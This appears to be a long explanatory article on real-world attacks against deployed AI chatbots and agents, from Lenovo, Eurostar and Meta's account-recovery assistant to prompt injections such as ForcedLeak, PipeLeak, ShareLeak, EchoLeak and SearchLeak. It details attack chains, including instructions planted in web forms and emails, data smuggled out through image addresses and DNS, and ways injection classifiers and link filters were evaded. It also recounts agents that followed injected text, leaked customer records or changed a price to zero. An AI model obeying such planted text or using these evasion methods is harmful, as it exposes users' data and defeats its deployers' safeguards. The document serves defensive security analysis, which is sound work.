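| The bot disclosed its instructions | He obtained its system prompt and the model's name | A secret in the prompt, or another attack that used the details |
| The chat window ran code in replies | Harmless code ran in his own browser | A way to open the reply in another person's browser |
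| The server did not properly verify conversation and message identifiers | It accepted simple made-up strings in place of long random ones | A server that saved his messages under someone else's identifier and later displayed them to that person |

Everything Donald demonstrated affected only his own session. Security researchers call code that someone can run only in their own browser "self-XSS". He argued that the unverified identifiers created "a clear path" to stored XSS, in which one customer's code would appear in another customer's chat, but he did not test this. City AM's *Eurostar's new AI chatbot left customers exposed* quotes the firm as saying it did not try to access other users' conversations or personal data.

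mldangelo, who works on Promptfoo, a tool for testing language models, argues in *Eurostar chatbot analysis* that the firm overstated its findings. In mldangelo's view, a vulnerability generally requires someone to cross a security boundary and cause demonstrated harm. Whether an attack could spread from Donald's chat to another customer's depended on how Eurostar stored and replayed conversations, which nobody had confirmed. A server can accept a made-up identifier without showing one visitor's messages to another. HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward researchers for reporting flaws, excludes self-XSS unless it affects other accounts.

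mldangelo is right about how severe the demonstrated flaws were, and Donald himself wrote that they "weren't desperately serious". But Lena shows how easily the same display flaw can become dangerous. Lenovo's bot handed conversations to employees, which gave the attacker's code a route into someone else's browser. A company could add that feature to a harmless help bot without touching the code that displays its replies.

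Eurostar told City AM that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that a customer login protected all data. This limited what the model could reveal, but it did not fully address the scripting problem, because a script runs with the permissions of the victim's browser, and the victim may already be logged in. If Donald's code had reached another customer, the damage would have depended on how well Eurostar separated the chat window from its account pages.

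According to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025), the firm first reported the flaws on 11 June 2025 and received no reply for weeks. After it turned to LinkedIn, a Eurostar executive suggested that its persistence could look like blackmail. Eurostar later acknowledged that it had overlooked the first email. Willing reports that the firm confirmed the fixes before publishing, although Donald said he did not know whether Eurostar had fully fixed every issue.

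### How the wider attack works when the pieces are in place

In an authorised test of a customer's live system, the security company Quarkslab carried out the kind of attack that Donald only described. To protect the customer, Quarkslab's *From prompt to pwned* re-creates the attack on a fictional medical assistant.

The testers began with an ordinary user's account and got the model to include a script in its reply. The page ran the script, which could read the session cookie because the site had not marked it HttpOnly. At this point the testers could steal only their own cookie. But each conversation had a predictable web address, and the server never checked whether the person requesting a conversation owned it, so the testers could send the address to an administrator. If the administrator opened it while logged in, the script would send the testers the administrator's cookie, giving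 them control of the whole platform. INCIBE's advisory on the Millie chatbot described a similar missing ownership check, which exposed private messages even without a script.

An attacker may not need to send anyone a link if the bot reads text that strangers have posted elsewhere on the site. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) studied 17 chatbot plugins, ready-made components that website owners add to their pages. Fifteen could collect text from the owner's site without separating the owner's words from customers' comments. The researchers also picked 100 shopping sites at random and questioned the bots on the 36 that displayed reviews or comments on their product pages. Thirteen of those bots gave details from the reviews. The researchers planted nothing and did not test for XSS. But if such a site also displayed its bot's replies as HTML, a malicious review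 could lead the bot to send a script to any customer who asked about the product.

Eurostar's mistake of trusting the conversation history is also common. Kaya and colleagues found that eight of the 17 plugins accepted a history from the visitor's browser without checking whether anyone had altered it. Visitors could forge the bot's earlier replies and, in seven of the eight, add messages that appeared to come from the deployer, which influence a model more than a user's messages do. Forged histories made attackers three to eight times more effective at getting a bot to do things it wasn't intended to do, such as write program code.

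About 8,000 websites used the eight plugins in August 2024, but fewer had exposed bots, since only 125 of 200 sites in a wider spot check had a working bot. The makers of the most popular plugin, used by about half the affected sites, fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. A deployer can avoid the problem by keeping the conversation on its own server or by verifying every message the browser sends back.

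### Are these just old web bugs?

Cross-site scripting is much older than language models. In *A4 2004 Cross Site Scripting* (2004), OWASP warned that it could occur wherever a web application put a user's input into its output without validating it. On this view, Lenovo and Eurostar neglected a familiar precaution. Donald largely agreed, writing that the fixes were "not exotic" and that old web weaknesses still apply when a language model is involved.

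If Lenovo had escaped the replies of its chatbot, Lena, the browser would have shown the image code as text and sent no cookies, whatever the attacker persuaded the model to write. Eurostar could not escape everything, because its bot needed working links. It could have allowed only a short list of harmless HTML tags, or had the model name a help article and let ordinary software build the link. Both companies could also have used a content security policy, which limits the scripts and other resources a browser may load. OWASP recommends both escaping and a content security policy, and advises developers to treat the model like any other user.

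Lena gave outsiders a new way to get code onto the page. In older XSS attacks, a programmer could trace the visitor's text through the software to the page. A model writes new text, so the code in its reply need not appear in the same form in the visitor's message. A filter that looks for code in messages can therefore miss a request that describes or encodes the code. *Lenovo’s AI chatbot just opened the door to the next big cyberstorm* (2025), an opinion article London Loves Tech published the day after the Lenovo disclosure, argued that calling the case a revival of XSS missed the bigger issue, because AI systems "actively weaponize their own outputs" when an attacker asks. That wording is dramatic, since Lena had no aim of its own and the browser ran the code.

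Willing also mentions a Yellow.ai chatbot that researchers tricked into producing malicious HTML and scripts before the company fixed it. Companies may keep making this mistake because developers think of the bot's replies as their own company's text. Prompt injection makes that assumption unsafe. The remedy is still much more dependable than trying to make the model refuse, because it works on whatever the model produces, but it does not stop a manipulated bot from giving false information in plain words or revealing its system prompt.

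### A chatbot flaw that no customer could trigger

A flaw in Google's Dialogflow CX, a service for building chatbots, also exposed customers' conversations. Varonis, a data security company, reported in *Rogue Agent* (July 2026) that an attacker needed permission to edit at least one bot in the target's Google Cloud project, so typing to a bot was not enough. The attacker might therefore be an employee, a contractor or someone who had stolen one of their logins.

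Dialogflow lets a company's developers add their own Python code to a bot through a feature called Code Blocks. Google ran this code for all the bots in a project in one shared environment, and code from any of them could overwrite the file that controlled how the blocks ran. An attacker who could edit one bot could therefore read conversations with the project's other bots that used Code Blocks, and make those bots send any message the attacker chose, such as a request to log in again. The attacker could then restore the edited bot's original code, leaving nothing unusual in the console where developers manage it. Google's logs did not record the overwrite.

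A customer could not gain the editing permission by sending a message in the chat window. The attack did not depend on a model mistaking data for instructions, so it would have worked even if the bot had given only fixed answers. Escaping the replies would not have prevented it, because a fake login request can consist entirely of ordinary text. The solution was for Google to isolate the code and restrict what it could change.

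Varonis tested the attack only in its own Google Cloud environment. It reported the flaw in November 2025, and Google issued a first fix in April 2026 and a complete one in June. Varonis knew of no use by real attackers, and Google told Axios that it had no known indication of customer compromise (*Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*). Varonis still advises companies to check past changes to their bots for edits by people who rarely make them or from unusual network addresses.

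## Meta's account recovery assistant: a public chatbot that could reset passwords

In spring 2026 attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant. Meta had connected the assistant to its password-reset system, and the attackers asked it to use their own email addresses for the resets. Researchers had found the flaws at Lenovo, Eurostar and Google before any known attack, but Meta learned of this one after attackers had exploited it for weeks.

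Account recovery is hard to automate because an impostor can tell the same story as the locked-out owner. In *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), Meta conceded that its support had not always met expectations and announced that it was testing an AI assistant on Facebook. It also said its systems had become better at recognising a person's usual device and familiar locations, and that people could take an optional selfie video to prove their identity. Meta reported a relative increase of more than 30 per cent in the success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the US and Canada that year. It did not give the starting rate, and the figure predates the assistant's arrival on Instagram.

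Meta (2026) released the assistant widely in March, promising that it would resolve account problems "from start to finish" and typically respond in under five seconds. At first it could carry out most actions only on Facebook. But Meta had also begun offering it to people who could not log in to either service, starting with selected cases in the US and Canada. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, calls the system that attackers used High Touch Support. A locked-out user could ask it to send a password reset link to their email address.

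### How the attackers took over accounts

Most of the detail comes from the attackers. The security news site Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video that pro-Iranian hackers posted on Telegram. *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a similar step-by-step account from the technology site TechCrunch. In its letter, Meta confirms the central failure but describes it differently.

| Stage | In the attackers' videos | In Meta's letter |
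|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The attacker uses a VPN, a service that disguises a computer's location, to appear to be near the account's owner | Not mentioned |
| Request | The attacker asks the assistant to link the account to a new email address | Someone asks for a reset link and gives an address that does not belong to the account |
| Delivery | The assistant sends a one-time code to the new address | The system sends a reset link to that address |
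| Reset | The attacker types the code into the chat, gets a reset button and chooses a new password | The attacker resets the password |
| Entry | The attacker takes over the account | The attacker can log in if the owner has not turned on two-factor authentication |

404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first news report of the attack, quotes the message shown in one video. In a short, polite request, the attacker names the target account, presents the new address as their own and promises to pass on the code. The request contains no fake system message and no instruction to ignore rules.

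The code proved only that the attacker could open their own mailbox, although the exchange looked like an identity check. The attacker never needed access to the account owner's email. TechCrunch confirmed that the mailbox in the video had received the code, according to Dagens PS's *Hackare fick Metas egen AI att lämna ut Instagramkonton*.

### How many accounts the attackers reached

Meta told the state of Maine that the breach affected 20,225 people. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, more than six weeks later. Attackers may have known about the flaw before the breach. According to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), 404 Media found that Telegram users had been discussing it since March, the month Meta released the assistant.

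The Nebraska letter covers 37 users in the state. Meta counted people whose passwords had been reset through the support tool, who did not have two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an unauthorised person had probably entered. Meta calls the number an upper bound because some of them may have been owners recovering their own accounts.

The *New York Times* obtained a larger figure from internal Meta documents. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reports that the attack affected about 34,000 accounts and that attackers breached 20,000 of them. The article doesn't explain the difference, but the other 14,000 may include accounts that the attackers could not enter even after resetting the password. The documents also show that more than 3,500 accounts had their usernames taken and changed. An owner recovering an account would have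 little reason to change its username, so 3,500 is a reasonable minimum for the number of hostile takeovers.

Some attackers wanted valuable usernames. Short ones from Instagram's early days sell for thousands of dollars, and the hackers behind the Telegram video claimed to have taken names worth more than half a million dollars in total. Others wanted an audience for propaganda. Someone posted pro-Iranian messages from the account of the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member, and similar propaganda appeared on the Obama White House's dormant account. Meta confirmed that hackers had taken the White House account but disputed that they had used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026).

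Anyone who got into an account could also read its private messages and see the owner's phone number, email address and date of birth. Meta said it did not know what, if anything, the attackers had looked at.

Two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof such as a code from the owner's phone, kept the attackers out. Engadget initially cited researchers who said that accounts with this protection had also been taken over, but Meta's letter contradicts them, and the hackers who posted the video said the method failed on such accounts. The protection worked because Instagram's login system asked for the second proof regardless of what anyone had said to the assistant.

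### Did the attackers trick the assistant?

Many press accounts said they did. Krebs on Security used the word, as did This Week in Security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026). Ian Goldin, a researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs that chatbots are vulnerable to persuasion in the same way as human support staff. Borecraft's *Instagram's AI support bot got talked into resetting strangers' passwords* (2026) said the attack was prompt injection if the early reports were right. Aiden Sinnott of the security company Sophos also considered it a kind of prompt injection, according to bzh.life's *Хакери зламали Instagram-акаунт Білого дому часів Обами через ШІ-помічника Meta* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on one in the *Guardian*.

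Meta rejects this explanation. In its letter, the company said the support tool "functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in a separate code path, which failed to check whether the address someone gave matched the one on the account. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone told the *New York Times* that internal back-end checks had failed and that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself".

Willison (2026), in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, also doubted that the attack qualified as prompt injection. But he blamed Meta's design, which let a support bot skip through the whole recovery process. He advised never giving such a bot the power to hand over an account in one step.

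Under either explanation, the attackers would still have taken the accounts even if Meta's model had been perfectly robust, always following its deployer's instructions no matter what a stranger typed. The assistant's job was to help locked-out people get a reset link. If Meta is right, a robust model would have passed the request on as instructed, and the faulty code would have sent the link to the wrong mailbox. If Willison is right, the deployer had given the model excessive power, and a model that obeyed its deployer perfectly would have used it.

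Meta has not published the system prompt, so it is harder to test the idea that the attackers tricked the assistant. If Meta instructed the model to use only the address already on the account, the attackers got it to break a rule, and a robust model would have refused. If Meta only instructed it to make sure it was dealing with the owner, robustness would have helped much less, because the attackers appeared to be in the right place and typed back the right code. A model could have followed that instruction faithfully and still mistaken them for the owner. If the prompt contained no instruction about ownership, the attackers had no instruction to override.

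Meta is probably right about the immediate cause, since a working address check would have stopped the attack under any of these prompts. But that doesn't clear the product as a whole. An ordinary reset form asks for a username and sends a link to the address on file, with no field for entering a different one. A chat window accepts any request, including ones the programmers of the older reset system may never have expected. Somewhere between the chat and that system, Meta's software accepted an address supplied by a stranger. The location of the mistake matters for assigning blame inside Meta, but customers were exposed to the assistant and the code behind it together.

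The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that Meta had probably blocked this tactic but that there were many others, which "cannot be blocked as a class", and that chatbots are not trustworthy enough for this application. He is right if the model decides who owns an account, because an attacker can always try another story. But his argument is much weaker if the model has no part in that decision, since a check that compares two email addresses returns the same result however the attacker words the request.

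The Next Web overstated the safety of human support when it argued that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity. The same article mentions that thieves used to steal usernames by bribing phone company staff to transfer a victim's number. A dishonest or careless employee who can reset passwords without restriction is also dangerous, and a check in the software protects accounts whether an employee or a chatbot handles the request.

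### Two ways to handle the same request

Suppose Mara has an account with her email address on file. An impostor opens the support chat, claims to be Mara and asks for a password reset to be sent to a different address. In the first design below, the model is supposed to establish who the user is through the conversation. In the second, ordinary code checks the user's identity, and the model only passes the request along.

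| Stage | Conversation establishes identity | Code establishes identity |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can request | A reset for a named account, with a code sent to a named address | The start of recovery for a named account, with no field for an address |
| What the software checks | Whether the person in the chat can repeat the code | Which address the account already has |
| Who receives the message | The impostor | Mara |
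| Where the reset happens | In the chat, after the model accepts the code | On a separate page, which opens only from the link in Mara's email |
| What happens if the impostor fully controls the model | The impostor gets the account | Mara gets an email she did not ask for |

In the second design, the deployer can predict the damage even if the model does whatever an attacker tells it. The impostor might get it to generate a message saying that the reset has gone to the new address, but that would change nothing in the reset system. The model can still explain the process, answer in Mara's language and help her find the email, which is much of what makes a support assistant useful.

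Code outside the model should establish who is asking, and what that person may do, before any tool runs. This is the standard remedy for a confused deputy. If the user is already logged in, the software should take the account from the login session and ignore any account name in the conversation. In the lamp shop's order lookup, for example, the model could supply an order number, the website would add the customer's identity from the login, and the database would return the order only if it belonged to that customer.

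The strict design fails Mara if she has lost access to her old mailbox, and people in that position are among those who most need account recovery. She would have to prove her identity another way, perhaps with a device already associated with her account or a selfie video, both of which Meta had described in December. Separate software must record whether she passed. The model can guide her through the check but must not be able to declare it complete. Her location is poor evidence on its own, since the attackers imitated it with a VPN. A company could also notify the old address and wait a few days before making the change, to give the real owner time to object. Each of these steps will delay some honest users and shut out others, so a company that wants to resolve every problem within seconds will be tempted to skip them.

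The rule must also cover every action that could lead to a takeover. In the attackers' videos, the assistant first linked a new address to the account. If an impostor can do that to Mara's account, a later check that the reset address belongs to the account will pass, because the impostor's address is already on it. In its letter, Meta promises to verify addresses against existing account information before any reset. It does not mention restricting who can add an address, though it may have done both.

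### A chatbot that kept its rules and gave away customer records

Black Lantern Security, a company that monitors clients' internet-facing systems, came close to testing a robust model in practice. The company's *Artificial Foolishness* (2026) describes a chatbot found in a routine scan of a client's systems. The chatbot was a development version that should not have been on the public internet, and it automatically logged the tester in as an administrator.

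The tester spent about an hour on prompt injection, trying to get the system prompt by asking in another language, putting the request inside a story and encoding it. The model refused every time, but it freely explained that it turned users' requests into database queries and passed them to other AI agents to run. It also listed the tables those agents could read. When the tester asked for the full contents of a customer table, the chatbot replied that the table was too large to display and offered the first hundred rows instead. Those rows contained real, highly sensitive customer data. The client took the system offline the same day.

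One person's hour of failed attempts does not prove that the model is robust, and the model's resistance to them did not protect the data. The model was designed to fetch data, and nobody had specified, in its instructions or in the database, which data to withhold. Black Lantern reported the problem as excessive agency leading to sensitive information disclosure, two of OWASP's categories, and said it was not a traditional prompt injection.

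The case also shows that a permission check is only as reliable as the login before it. The software treated the tester as an administrator, so a check on whether this user could read customer records might well have passed. The client first needed a real login. It could then have given the chatbot a database account that could read only the tables it needed, and filled the development version with invented customer records. Black Lantern was working for the client, and its write-up does not mention any earlier intruder.

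### A travel agent that changed its own prices

*Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a travel-booking agent that Tenable, another security company, built as a test target. The researchers made it with Copilot Studio, a Microsoft service that lets people create agents without writing code, and connected it to a file of invented customers and card numbers. The agent could create, look up and edit reservations, and the researchers gave it restrictive instructions.

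The agent refused when they first asked which actions it could perform. They then rephrased the request to look like part of its own instructions, and it listed every action. This was an ordinary direct prompt injection, and a robust model would have resisted it.

The researchers didn't need this trick to get the card details. They had given the agent a function that fetched one reservation at a time, expecting this to limit each customer to one booking. When they asked for reservations 23 to 25, the agent ran the function three times and returned the card information from all three. Even if the model had strictly obeyed a limit of one booking per conversation, this would only have slowed a thief down, because the thief could start a new conversation for each reservation number. The function never checked whether the reservation belonged to the person asking. It also returned card details,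 which a customer doesn't need to see to change a travel date.

Finally, the researchers asked the agent to change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0, and it did. The agent was meant to let customers change their dates or number of guests, but its permission to edit reservations covered every field, including the price. A perfectly robust model with a clear instruction never to change prices would have prevented this, but an edit function that accepted only dates and guest numbers would have prevented it even with an imperfect model.

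Tenable gives much the same advice: companies should limit editing to specific fields and split up data stores so that an agent can access only the data it needs. These permissions are easy to get wrong in a tool designed for non-programmers. An employee who lets customers edit a booking may not realise that the price is part of the same record. Tenable also suggests monitoring requests and actions for signs of leakage, which can help a company notice an attack but may come too late to stop the first one.

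### What followed at Meta

Stone announced on 1 June that Meta had fixed the Instagram flaw. The next day more people reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked, according to The Next Web. This doesn't prove that the fix had failed, because some victims may have been slow to notice an earlier takeover, and people selling stolen usernames had reason to exaggerate.

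In the letter of 5 June, Meta said it had disabled the support tool on the day it identified the attack, removed the faulty code and cancelled all reset links created through the tool. It also made the owners of affected accounts prove their identity before they could log in again. It promised to correct the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems across its services.

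Isaac and Tan quote an internal document describing a response that sounds narrower. In it, staff agreed "to leave all products on" and pause a single experiment, named "IG Forgot Password Chat". This is consistent with the letter if that experiment was the disabled tool, but Meta has not publicly connected the two.

It is also unclear whether Meta has brought the recovery chat back. Meta's *Customer support* page continued to advertise password resets, contact information changes and help for logged-out users. But the page describes these actions as available on Facebook and "coming soon to Instagram", much as the March announcement did, so Meta may not have updated it. Dagens PS later reported that the recovery feature would expand to more countries, apparently based on the same wording.

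The legal response appears modest so far. In its Maine filing, Meta gave 19 June as the date for notifying users and said it had not offered them identity theft protection. Class Action U, a site that recruits people for lawsuits, has advertised for affected users to come forward, but this does not show that anyone has sued. No regulator appears to have published findings on the breach, and Meta does not seem to have released a technical explanation that would let outsiders judge the fix.

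Meanwhile, Meta continued to sell the same kind of automation to other companies. Isaac and Tan report that in early June the company introduced a "business agent" that lets organisations use chatbots to book appointments and complete transactions on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

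## Salesforce and Microsoft: instructions planted in web forms and emails

The people who stole Instagram accounts chatted with Meta's assistant directly. An attacker can also plant instructions in a sales enquiry or an email that an employee's agent will later read. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers demonstrated this kind of indirect prompt injection on business products from Salesforce and Microsoft.

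The attacker never sees the agent's reply, so they need another way to extract the stolen data. Salesforce and Microsoft put much of their effort into blocking such routes, but researchers kept finding new ones.

### How a sales enquiry got customer records out of Agentforce

Companies use Salesforce's customer relationship management (CRM) software to keep records of their customers and prospects, and its Agentforce platform to build agents that work with those records. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature puts an enquiry form on a public website and turns each submission into a lead, the record of a potential customer. According to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*, outsiders such as conference attendees fill in these forms.

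The security company Noma found that a stranger could use the form to plant instructions for the agent. It reported the flaw to Salesforce on 28 July 2025 and named it ForcedLeak. The Hacker News (2025) lists five steps:

1. The attacker submits the form with instructions in its Description field.
2. An employee asks Agentforce about the new lead.
3. The agent reads the lead and follows the planted instructions along with the employee's request.
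4. It queries the CRM for information about other leads.
5. The data leaves in a request for an image from a domain the attacker controls.

The employee does nothing unusual, since the agent was bought to review new leads. The planted text can stay in the CRM until someone reviews the lead.

The Description field accepts up to 42,000 characters (Paganini, 2025, *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*), or roughly 7,000 words of English, which is enough to hide elaborate instructions in plenty of harmless text. But the attack text Willison quotes in *ForcedLeak* is only a few hundred characters long, so it would have fit in a much smaller field.

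The text consists of four numbered requests. The first is for the number of leads, and the second is a trivial question about mixing colours. Dataconomy (2025) explains that the researchers had tested whether the agent would follow instructions unrelated to its work. It did, which suggested that little confined it to sales. The third request is for the leads' email addresses in a form that fits inside a web address. The fourth is to end the reply with an image whose web address contains those email addresses.

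That image sent the data out the same way as in OWASP's example of the summarised web page. According to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, the Noma researchers ran a server that logged the browser's request. Lenovo's chatbot had to write an image with code attached to collect the cookie, but ForcedLeak needed no code because the agent had already written the stolen data into the image's address.

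Salesforce's pages had a content security policy that let the browser load images only from approved domains. But the registration of one approved domain had expired, and Noma bought the domain for about five dollars. A content security policy checks a domain's name but not who owns it, so the browser sent the data to Noma's server.

Dataconomy's report calls ForcedLeak an equivalent of cross-site scripting for the AI era. The two attacks arrive in the same way, with a stranger saving text on a company's system that takes effect later in someone else's session. The comparison fits the remedy less well, because escaping the form's contents would have done little. Most of the planted text was ordinary English with no special characters to neutralise. Escaping the agent's reply would have worked, however, as it would have at Lenovo.

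The agent also had far more access than the task required, since it could read other leads when the employee had asked about only one. If the software had given it only that record, the attacker would have received only a copy of their own enquiry. Willison and Bista proposed this restriction for handling text from outsiders. However, an agent restricted in this way could not compare a new lead with existing customers.

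Noma rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10. The company had recently raised $100 million for a product that protects AI agents, SecurityWeek reports, so it had a commercial interest in a high score. But Salesforce accepted that the flaw was real and changed its product in response.

### What Salesforce's fix left open

Salesforce regained control of the expired domain and began enforcing its Trusted URLs list on Agentforce, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. BeyondMachines' *Critical flaw in Salesforce Agentforce enables data exfiltration through AI agent exploitation* dates the enforcement to 8 September 2025, six weeks after Noma's report. Salesforce told Salesforce Ben that its patches "prevent output in Agentforce agents from being sent to untrusted URLs".

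This repair was sensible because it did not rely on the model to recognise an attack. An agent could still follow a stranger's instructions and write an image with an attacker's address in it, but the software would not use that address. Noma also recommended that companies check the fields outsiders fill in, look for injections and clean the data. This is difficult when a field lets people write whatever they like, because real customers may also write instructions, such as "please email me your full price list".

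The Trusted URLs list covered web addresses, but in April 2026 another security company, Capsule, showed that an agent could send the data by email instead. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) describes this attack, PipeLeak, which also began with a public lead form. When an employee asked the agent to review the lead, the agent followed the planted instructions, fetched records with its ordinary function for looking up leads, and emailed them to an outside address. It could do this for many records at once. The site Claw Times, relaying a VentureBeat report on the research, adds that Capsule found no limit on the volume.

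A sales agent can do without images from unfamiliar websites, but it needs email because much of its value lies in replying to prospects, most of whom are strangers. Restricting the agent to emailing only the person who sent the enquiry would not have stopped PipeLeak, because the attacker sent the enquiry and could have put their own address on the form. Limiting which records the agent could read while working on the enquiry would have helped much more.

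Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection but called the way the data leaked "configuration-specific", CSO Online reports. It pointed out that customers could turn on a setting that made the agent wait for a person's approval. Capsule objected that approving every step defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent, and that the real problem was an insecure default. Capsule had the stronger argument about the default, and Salesforce seems to have conceded the point. After VentureBeat published its story, a spokesperson said the company had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that human confirmation was now on by default when an agent sends email, according to Claw Times.

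Human confirmation can stop this kind of theft if ordinary software, rather than the agent, shows the employee the real recipient and the full message. An email listing two hundred other companies' contact details would look wrong to almost anyone, but a short reply containing three phone numbers might seem normal, particularly to someone who approves dozens of messages a day. If the approval box shows only the agent's own summary of the message, the attacker's text can influence that summary too.

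OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an AI-written incident summary, credits both Salesforce and Microsoft with patches, but the Salesforce claim should be treated with caution. Claw Times reports that when Capsule disclosed PipeLeak, Salesforce had neither assigned it a CVE number nor issued a public advisory. A remedy for one "specific scenario" may also be narrower than a patch for the underlying problem.

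Researchers later got around the web address restriction too. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports on SalesBleed, a group of weaknesses that the security company Zenity disclosed in September 2026. The attack again started with text in a web form, but the data left through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory for turning names into numerical addresses. Before a computer connects to a website, it looks up the site's name, and that request eventually reaches a server that the domain's owner chooses. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive data added to the front of the domain name, even if nobody loads a page from it. Salesforce fixed the bypass in August, nearly a year after it started enforcing the restriction.

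### ShareLeak and the question of whether the patch worked

Capsule published PipeLeak together with ShareLeak, a similar attack on Microsoft's Copilot Studio, the agent-building service that Tenable used for its travel-booking test. The attacker opened a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing a company's files and lists, and filled a field such as "comments" with text that imitated a system message. CSO Online explains that the agent's software joined this text to the deployer's instructions, and the model treated the attacker's text as though it had the deployer's authority.

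The agent then searched the SharePoint lists it was connected to, collected customers' names, addresses and phone numbers, and sent them out by email. According to CSO Online, the text passed straight from the form to the agent. In PipeLeak, by comparison, the planted text did nothing until an employee asked about the lead.

Capsule reported the flaw on 24 November 2025 and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026, according to Claw Times. Microsoft published it a week later as CVE-2026-21520, officially recorded in MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). Copilot Studio runs on Microsoft's computers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft rated the flaw 7.5 out of 10 (high), while Capsule called it critical. It was still unusual for a prompt injection to get a CVE number, and the case for one is stronger here than for the Millie chatbot because an outsider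 could reach customer data.

Press accounts disagree about how well Microsoft's protections held. Claw Times claims that the January patch did not fully stop the leak. CSO Online, which received Capsule's findings before publication, reports only that the data left "even when Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged suspicious behavior". It describes this as part of the original attack, mentions the patch afterwards, and does not suggest that Capsule got data out of the patched product.

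CSO Online's version is the more credible of the two. The outlet had the findings, and its version would explain how the stronger claim arose, since people could easily shorten "Microsoft's protection flagged the attack and the data left anyway" to "Microsoft's fix failed". It is still a second-hand account of Capsule's tests, and it does not establish that the patch would stop a differently worded attack.

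If a safety check raises a flag without stopping the action, an administrator may see the alert only after the customer list has been stolen. When an agent can send email, the check needs to hold flagged messages until someone has reviewed them.

An earlier Copilot Studio case gives some reason to doubt patches for this kind of flaw. In an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, researchers describe building an agent on the platform and getting it to leak data without any click from a victim. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it within two months. Microsoft had not explained the fix, but the researchers inferred from their own tests that it was mainly a classifier, a filter trained to recognise injections, and that it had in effect blacklisted their wording. If they were right, the fix blocked the attack text but left the agent able to do everything the attack had required.

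Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026) shows that Capsule published both reports on the day it launched a product to block unsafe actions by agents. The findings help sell that product, which is a reason to discount how strongly Capsule describes them. Microsoft's CVE and Salesforce's change of default are better evidence that the attacks worked.

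### EchoLeak: when receiving an email is enough

A company can take down a public form more easily than it can stop accepting email. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word and Teams, answers an employee's questions by searching the messages and files the employee can open. Anyone who knows the employee's email address can add a message to what Copilot searches.

Aim Labs, a security research group, reported an attack of this kind to Microsoft in January 2025. It became public in June as EchoLeak, or CVE-2025-32711, after Microsoft had rolled out a fix. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions. Researchers call the attack zero-click because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. It worked only if the employee used Copilot and Copilot selected the email as relevant to the employee's question. Aim Labs suggested that an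 attacker could make this more likely by sending a long email that covered many common office topics, so that some passage would match a likely question.

The attack got past all of the several security barriers Microsoft had set up. The first was a classifier meant to catch injected instructions before they reached the model. According to Willison, Aim Labs evaded it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning Copilot or AI. Emails normally tell their readers to do things, so a filter that blocked such emails would block much of a company's email.

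The next barrier removed links to outside websites from Copilot's replies. Models usually write links and images in Markdown, a simple notation that software turns into formatted text. Markdown has two ways of writing a link, and Microsoft's software checked only the common one. It also missed images written the other way. This was more serious because a browser loads images automatically, while a user has to click a link.

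The last barrier was a content security policy, but it approved a Microsoft Teams address that would fetch material from any other address included in the request. The browser therefore requested the image from Teams, which passed the request on to the attacker's server with the private data still in it. Microsoft still controlled the approved domain used in EchoLeak, whereas an outsider had gained control of the one used in ForcedLeak.

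The attacker didn't need an account at the target company for any of these steps. The attack could expose any data that the employee's Copilot could find and had brought into the context, so targeting a finance director would generally yield more than targeting a new intern.

### SearchLeak: one click on a genuine Microsoft link

In June 2026 Varonis, the company that found the Dialogflow flaw, published another attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, although this one required a click. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains how the attack combined three weaknesses to send out an employee's private data.

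The first involved the web address of Copilot's search page. An address can include search terms, and opening it runs the search. Copilot also treated those terms as instructions. An attacker could put instructions in a link and send it to an employee by email or chat. If the employee clicked the link, Copilot would follow the instructions as though the employee had typed them. Varonis says that anti-phishing tools did not block the link because it led to a real Microsoft website.

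SearchLeak falls between direct and indirect injection because an outsider wrote the text, but it reached the model as the user's own message. Training a model to distrust retrieved documents would therefore not have helped.

The second weakness was timing. Microsoft's software wrapped HTML in Copilot's replies so that the browser would display it as text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. Until then, the reply appeared on the page piece by piece, and the browser requested an image as soon as its tag appeared, before the software had wrapped the tag.

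The third weakness was in the content security policy, which blocked images from unknown domains but allowed them from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing lets people search by image and fetches the image from any address they supply. The employee's browser sent Bing a request containing the attacker's address and the stolen data, and Bing's server then contacted the attacker. The policy could not block this last step because it governs only what the browser does.

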